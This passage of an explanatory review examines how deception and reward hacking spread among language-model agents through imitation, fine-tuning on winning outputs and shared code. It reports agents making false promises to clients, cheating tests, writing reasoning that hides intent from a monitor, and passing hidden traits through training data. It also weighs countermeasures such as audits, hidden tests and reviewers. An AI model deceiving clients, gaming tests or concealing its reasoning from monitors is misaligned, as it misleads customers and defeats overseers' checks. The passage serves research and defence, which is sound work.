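| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
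| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |

Every model won more and deceived more after it revised its instructions. This is good evidence that an agent told to reflect on how to win may become less honest, but weak evidence of evolution, because no strategy spread through a population. Only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, and it did so once, based on its own session. Deception was also common before the revision, so the experiment shows it increasing rather than first appearing.

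The table doesn't show that deception caused the extra wins. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most, by 20 percentage points, but its win rate rose the least. The revised instructions may also have made bids clearer or more relevant, which the client might have rewarded.

The win rates before revision are puzzling. They match the results for single-round bids, where GPT-5 won 6% of contracts as the first bidder and 4% as the second. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the two rates should add up to about 100%. If the earlier figures are too low for some technical reason, part of the improvement is a return to ordinary odds. A bidder would expect to win half its contracts against an equal opponent, and no model in the table won more than that after revision.

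The measures of deception are also inconsistent. Under Ying and colleagues' formulas, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one when each session has only one turn. For GPT-5's single-round bids, the paper reports 94% of sessions and 64% of turns.

GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor. Agents may therefore have learned what appeals to GPT-4o in particular, and any blind spot it has would affect both the choice of winner and the count of lies. To check GPT-4o's judgments, Ying and colleagues had two human experts review 50 sessions. The experts agreed with the client's choice in 96% of cases and agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. This makes a large error in judging individual sessions less likely, but it doesn't explain the inconsistent totals.

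A test of stability would put a few honest agents among many liars and compare their earnings. The closest the study comes is its smaller experiment, with three models and ten scenarios. There, the Gemini agent mentioned earlier won every contract when steered towards honesty, and Kimi won 90% when steered towards deception. But the agents steered towards honesty still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, so their results don't show how truthful bidders would do.

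Ying and colleagues also argue that deceptive strategies work in a wider range of scenarios than honest ones. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine after being steered towards deception, but Qwen won in only 67% after being steered towards honesty. A strategy that works on many kinds of job would be more useful to copy, so this difference could matter a great deal for imitation. With nine scenarios, however, the difference for Qwen is only about three contracts. In real markets, a promise that fits every job is also more likely to be broken.

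### Training on winning texts

Firms can also copy successful strategies by training the model itself on them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had produced it, and discarded the other version.

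This is a form of payoff-biased imitation. The two versions supply the variation, the audience's vote is the payoff, and the trained model learns to write more like the winner. A firm would be doing the same if it trained its own agent on its rivals' most successful pitches. In this experiment, each model copied only its own writing, and only once, so no tactic passed from one agent to another.

The next table shows results for the training method that did better on average of the two tested. This method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

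| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's summary makes the pattern look more dramatic by reporting relative changes and combining results from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deceptive marketing figure from the method in the table. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

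Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so the rise for Llama's sales pitches amounts to about 27 misleading pitches instead of about 23, which could easily be chance. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance. The fall for Llama's posts, from about 80 to 57, is at least as well supported as the rises in the sales and election tasks. El and Zou report that their figures barely changed when they repeated the check for false claims, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

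The gains in persuasion also appeared with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

False claims can explain only a small part of this success. Even if each additional misleading message turned an even contest into a certain win, this would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama's sales pitches gained in win rate, and about 1.6 of the 7.5 points that Qwen's social media posts gained. Unless the check missed most of the false claims, the models became more persuasive mainly in other ways, and false claims increased alongside those changes.

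One of El and Zou's examples suggests how honesty declined. Before training, the model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. Buyers tend to like specific details, and a model that learns to supply them will sometimes invent them. If that is the mechanism, honesty declined much as accuracy did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, because selection favoured a trait connected with it. A firm could then make its agent less honest by copying winners, even if the winners had not won by lying.

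### The missing combination

The next table compares the experiments on four features that a direct test of dishonest imitation would need. Selection over generations means that successful strategies repeatedly replace others. Experiments where copying passes on a fixed label, such as an attitude, do not need a control for rewriting.

| Experiment | Copying from successful peers | Selection over generations | Control for rewriting bias | Measure of false claims |
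|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Willis and colleagues | yes | yes | not needed | no |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | yes | yes | not needed | no |
| Han and colleagues | possibly | no | no | no |
| Ying and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| El and Zou | no, from its own texts | one round | no | yes |

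None of the experiments in the table has all four features. Vaid's coding experiments measured cheating and showed that agents copy it from their peers, but they didn't replace less successful agents with more successful ones. Every experiment also lacks a fifth feature, a delayed penalty when a customer discovers a false claim. The predictions about detection and delayed refunds in earlier sections therefore remain untested on language-model agents.

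The parts for such an experiment already exist. Pilgrim and colleagues' procedure for replacing bankrupt agents could run in Ying and colleagues' bidding arena, with an auditor to count false promises and refunds that fall due several rounds after each sale. One set of runs would replace agents at random, to measure the rewriting bias. Other runs would vary the chance of detection, to see whether lying settles at a lower share as detection improves. In populations of 20, luck would obscure the differences, so the experiment would need many runs or more agents. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a full run of the donor game cost Vallinder and Hughes about $10 with their most expensive model.

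## What slows or reverses the spread

A countermeasure can change the rewards for dishonesty, what imitating agents see, which strategies they adopt, or which agents they meet. Most of the evidence comes from coding teams and cooperation games, so applying it to sales agents takes some guesswork.

### Detection and visible penalties

In the bidding market with the earlier payoffs (g = 2 and L = 5), the share of agents that lie settles at 95% when clients detect 10% of false promises and operators see only a fifth of each penalty. The marketplace could pay for audits that raise the detection rate to 40%, or it could publish every refund next to the agent's sales so that operators see the whole penalty. The table shows where the share of lying agents settles in each case.

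| | Detection rate 0.1 | Detection rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators see a fifth of the penalty | 95% | 80% |
| Operators see the whole penalty | 75% | 0% |

Publishing refunds or quadrupling the detection rate alone leaves most agents lying, but doing both ends the lying. Agents that copy others respond to the detection rate multiplied by the part of the penalty they can see. Publishing refunds makes that part five times as large, so it reduces lying slightly more than quadrupling detection does.

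The audits alone also waste a lot of money. At 80%, each liar loses 0.6 per round while an honest agent earns 1, but operators keep copying liars because they can't see most of the losses.

Both measures depend on accurate accusations. If clients also mistakenly penalise honest agents with probability f, only the difference between q and f deters lying. With q = 0.4, f = 0.1 and fully visible penalties, lying settles at 25% instead of zero, and honest agents earn 0.5 instead of 1.

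Detection also favours lies that are hard to catch. If an audit finds false delivery dates but not false claims about a firm's experience, copiers will see the second kind of lie succeed more often. Training can have a similar effect. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded coding agents for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

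### Reputation and choice of partner

Clients can also penalise a liar by taking their business elsewhere. The standard theory of reputation uses the donor game, where a gift costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient. Each player has an image score, which rises when it gives and falls when it refuses. Suppose everyone gives only to players with good scores. A player that refuses to give saves c, but it loses b if its next donor knows its score. Let q now stand for the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, and not for the chance of detection. Refusing then costs qb on average, so selfishness doesn't pay if

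qb > c.

If a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the donor, cooperation lasts only if donors know the recipient's reputation score in more than half of all encounters. Similarly, in a market, enough clients must look up an agent's record before hiring it.

Vallinder and Hughes explain why this arrangement is fragile. When everyone gives, players who check scores earn the same as players who give to anybody, so indiscriminate givers can become common by chance. Selfish players can then do well, because few donors refuse them. A client that hires agents without checking their records similarly relies on other clients to screen out dishonest ones.

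More elaborate rules can prevent this. When reputations can only be good or bad, theorists have found eight kinds of rule that keep cooperation stable. Under all of them, a player in good standing keeps that standing after refusing to help a player in bad standing. But these rules require more information, because an observer has to know whom the player refused. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, donors normally saw the recipient's last gift and up to two earlier gifts in the chain. When donors saw only the last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and did not develop among Gemini agents.

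Operators could also escape a bad record by relaunching an agent under a new name. Attaching the record to the firm would make this harder, although a firm can change its name too.

A reputation based on the wrong measure can reward cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested orchestrators, which assign work to other agents. Each orchestrator chose among four coding agents after seeing their past code and test results. One had learned during training to cheat the tests. Several orchestrators chose this agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, even though their instructions were to get tasks solved correctly.

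### Punishment that costs the punisher

In a second version of the donor game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Vallinder and Hughes found that this option made groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents richer on average, made groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, and had little effect on GPT-4o groups. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude. Each unit spent on punishment removes three units from the pair's total, so frequent punishment quickly depletes a group's resources.

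Claude punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so if the option to punish helped those groups, it must have worked mainly as a threat. Their results also varied widely between runs, so some of the gain may be luck.

Agents in a market could abuse a power to punish. A dishonest sales agent might file false complaints against honest rivals, and the resulting penalties would make honest selling less profitable instead of protecting it.

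### Scores that include late losses

Nearly every dishonest agent looks successful until the refunds on its contracts fall due. An operator can avoid being misled by this early success if it waits until then to rank a strategy. Waiting also delays the spread of good strategies, and the operator still needs records that link refunds to prompts.

Averaging over more results reduces the role of luck, but slowly. In the earlier example with ten liars among 100 agents, a liar leads the leaderboard 88% of the time after 50 rounds. This falls to about 36% after 200 rounds and to under 10% after 400. An operator may change an agent's prompt or model several times before the agent completes 400 contracts.

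Ranking strategies instead of agents works much faster. If the marketplace pools the results of all ten liars, lying has less than a 1% chance of looking better than honesty after 50 rounds. But the marketplace must know which strategy each agent uses, and firms may not want to reveal their prompts.

### Checking work before others can copy it

In Vaid's coding teams, a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected. They could see from the rejection label that the cheat had failed review, but they could still copy the code. Deleting the entry would remove the method and the example as well as the apparent reward.

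Vaid leaves the question of whether removing cheats stops their spread to future research. Agents cheated far less when no cheat was in view, which is indirect evidence that it does. Removing a cheat can't stop agents from using it if they have already read it or discover it themselves. Removal could also destroy evidence, so a team might move rejected cheats to a store that its agents can't read.

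Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. This prevents work that cheats on the visible tests from being marked as accepted, but someone has to write the extra tests and keep them secret.

Hu and colleagues worked out how accurate a check has to be. They studied chains in which each agent reads k passing solutions by the previous agent before writing its own. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing solutions by about

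R = kθ/u,

where θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k examples, and u is the chance that it passes the tests when it has seen none. Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if it is above. A reviewer that accepts a fraction a of cheats and a fraction h of other passing work changes R to R × a/h.

Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheats came with comments justifying them. To stop the spread, a reviewer would then have to accept cheats less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing work. A reviewer that accepts 10% of cheats and 80% of other work reduces R to 0.43, and cheating dies out. If it still accepts 10% of cheats but only 20% of other work, R is 1.7 and cheating spreads. A very strict reviewer can therefore fail, because it also rejects honest solutions that would dilute the cheats.

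The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3. The formula also describes only the early stage of spread, so cheating could grow even with R below 1 once it was common.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers blocked most cheats, though even the most reliable ones rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when told that the code had passed its tests, so it is probably better not to tell them. Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating in every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes.

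The comments seem to help cheats spread. As cheats passed along the Gemini chains, the excuses in their comments became more frequent and more persuasive. For cheats without such comments, R was below 1. Stripping comments from shared code might therefore be an easy way to slow the spread, although honest code would lose its explanations too.

### Tracing and testing a strategy before adopting it

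A provenance record lists a strategy's history, including the model that wrote it, the data behind it and any later changes. If one copy turns out to be dishonest, the record helps operators find the others, but pasted skill files usually lack such a record.

Provenance matters most for training data, because a reader can miss a trait hidden in the data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the experimenters told a GPT-4.1 nano teacher that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student trained on the rest named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

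Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of data and testing the model that produced it, but they did not try either. Their evidence is limited because the effect was strong for only two of five animals, and the teacher and student were the same model.

Another approach is to trace a trait to particular training examples and delete them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ranked examples by their estimated influence on the finished model. Filtering this way worked well for a Qwen model with a hidden preference for dogs and less well for one that preferred elephants. For an OLMo model, ranking whole examples mostly made no difference. The best method overall was to find the individual tokens that teachers with other favourite animals would have written differently. An operator that doesn't know which trait to look for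 can't make that comparison.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes two further defences. Inoculation prompting takes the instruction that caused the teacher's trait and adds it to the student's training examples. This is meant to make the student associate the trait with the instruction and not show it otherwise, but it requires knowing the instruction. Consensus decoding uses several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that only a minority of them carry. It stops these traits from showing, but a model trained on an affected dataset still learns them.

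Training all of a model's weights might also help, since hidden transfer disappeared when Nief and colleagues did this. But they note that OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method used by its fine-tuning service, where earlier researchers reliably found the effect. Customers therefore can't tell whether they are exposed.

An operator can test how its own agent behaves with a strategy, wherever the strategy came from. To test a new sales prompt, it could have the agent bid on invented contracts and compare the agent's promises with the firm's real schedule. If the agent lies in 5% of bids, 60 test bids have a 95% chance of including at least one lie. If it lies in 1%, the operator needs about 300 test bids for the same chance.

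Such tests should include situations where honest work fails. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 copied a cheat on its first attempt less than 1% of the time. But when its first attempt failed and it could try again, it went on to cheat on 15% of problems after seeing three of the cheating agent's solutions, and on 25% after seeing ten. A test limited to first attempts would have missed this. Tests can also miss an agent that lies only when it thinks the client cannot check.

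### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid tested whether an honest teammate could stop the copying by posting a team-chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. When the record showed one cheater among six teammates, without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two. A chat message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect.

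After the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same warning accompanied an unlabelled cheat. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

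Warnings also worked in the networks of 256 agents. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But planted honest agents made up a quarter of each network, and a real market may not have so many. An agent that believes every warning is also easy to manipulate, because a rival could falsely warn it that an honest method breaks the rules.

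### Seed agents and reminders

A seed agent is trained to influence the agents around it. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, made one by training a Qwen model on arguments for cooperating in a game between two teams of five. In each round, team members argue in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team or exploit it. Unmodified Qwen teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, while teams with one seed agent cooperated in 62.2%.

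One vote out of five can't decide the result, so the seed has to persuade other members. When Hsing and colleagues let it state its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds. Some of the effect remained after an ordinary agent replaced the seed. In teams that had reached a high level of cooperation with one seed, the cooperation rate then fell from 92.6% to 64.3%.

Seeds had much less influence in a simulation where 100 agents met in pairs to trade. Among ordinary agents, 34.8% of attempted trades succeeded when there were no seeds. That rate was no higher when seeds made up 20% or 40% of the population, and rose only to 38.2% when they made up half. Bidding agents that never discuss strategy with their rivals resemble these traders more than the teams.

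The same method can spread bad behaviour. A seed trained to argue against cooperation reduced the cooperation rate in a Llama team from 62% to 13%. Anyone who lets trained persuaders into a group of agents therefore needs to know who trained them. The experiments measured cooperation, not honesty, and a seed that persuaded rival firms' agents to cooperate could organise a cartel.

Operators may be able to make their agents more resistant to the influence of badly behaved agents. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, gave four models personality questionnaires before and after games with two other players. When one of the other players had instructions to win by any means, Llama 3.3's agreeableness score fell by 32 points out of 100. Repeating the model's system prompt before each of its turns increased the fall to 46 points.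 Adding statements of values that the model had endorsed before the game, such as treating people with kindness, limited it to 6 points.

Chang and colleagues argue that repeating a prompt fails because it leaves out the model's good traits. The prompt's wording may be a simpler explanation, since it began by telling the model it was "a competitive game player". The effects also varied by model, and gpt-oss-120b changed little under any condition. A questionnaire score is weak evidence of whether an agent would lie to a client.

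### A named safety lead

Agents may ignore a problem because they assume it is another agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), a manager and eight coding agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch nearly all cases while keeping costs low, and could not fully do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had found.

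The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. Naming a lead without writing down the requirements helped some models but not others. Group chat and peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents faced a trade-off between safety and cost, with no cheat to copy. The results are still relevant to shared records, where a cheat can remain for years because nobody is responsible for removing it. In Mawer's coding tests, no agent removed the old special case it found. A lead agent could be made responsible for removing cheats, but one that copied them would have the authority to spread them.

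### A variety of models

Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating. In Hu and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its submissions after seeing three solutions from a cheating agent, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 4.7, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and under 1% for GPT-5.5. A team that mixes these models should therefore pass on fewer cheats than a team of only the most susceptible ones.

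But a mixed team may need far more resistant agents than susceptible ones to stop the spread. Suppose some agents never copy cheats but otherwise solve problems as often as the rest. If R is 3.4 for the susceptible agents, the resistant agents must make up about 71% of the team before cheating dies out. If most of a team already runs a susceptible model, adding a few agents that run other models will only slow the spread.

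If operators copy mainly from firms that use the same model, a variety of models can also divide the market into small groups, where chance has more influence. If ten of 100 agents use a dishonest tactic that slightly lowers earnings (βΔ = −0.1) and all the agents copy each other, the tactic has less than a 0.01% chance of taking over. If the market instead splits into ten groups of ten, with one dishonest agent in each, there is a 47% chance that at least one group ends up entirely dishonest. But each takeover affects only ten agents, and a single faulty model update can't make the whole market dishonest at once.

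### The price of blocking imitation

An operator or regulator who stopped agents from copying each other would keep dishonesty from spreading this way, but would also stop honesty from spreading in markets where honesty earns more. Suppose 75% of agents in the bidding market lie, and the detection rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with penalties fully visible. With β = 1 and one comparison per agent per round, copying reduces lying to 25% in about five rounds and to 10% in about twelve. If agents compared themselves with others only a tenth as often, the fall to 25% would take about 52 rounds. With no copying at all, lying would decline only as operators worked out for themselves that it no longer earned more than honesty.

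Limiting how quickly agents copy each other is useful while lying earns more than honesty, because it gives a marketplace time to improve its audits and publish refunds. Once honesty earns more, the same limit slows the remaining dishonest agents' switch to honest strategies.

Copying also spreads competence, which probably explains part of the large rise in accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market where wrong answers cost money.

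Honest examples can displace cheats. Hu and colleagues had one cheating agent and three ordinary agents solve the same problem, then asked another agent to write a final solution from their work. When no ordinary agent's solution passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 in this final role delivered a cheat in 43% of cases with one cheating agent and 23% with another. When at least one ordinary solution passed, the rates were zero and 0.4%, respectively. Some of the difference may be because the problems that no ordinary agent solved were harder.

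A second experiment controlled for difficulty by adding genuine solutions to the Gemini chains, where cheating had been spreading. This gave the agents more honest work to copy, and no reviewer removed any cheats. When the added solutions made up about 36% of candidate solutions, cheating persisted. At about 53%, close to the level the formula for R had predicted, it declined, and at about 69% it disappeared from all three chains by the third agent.
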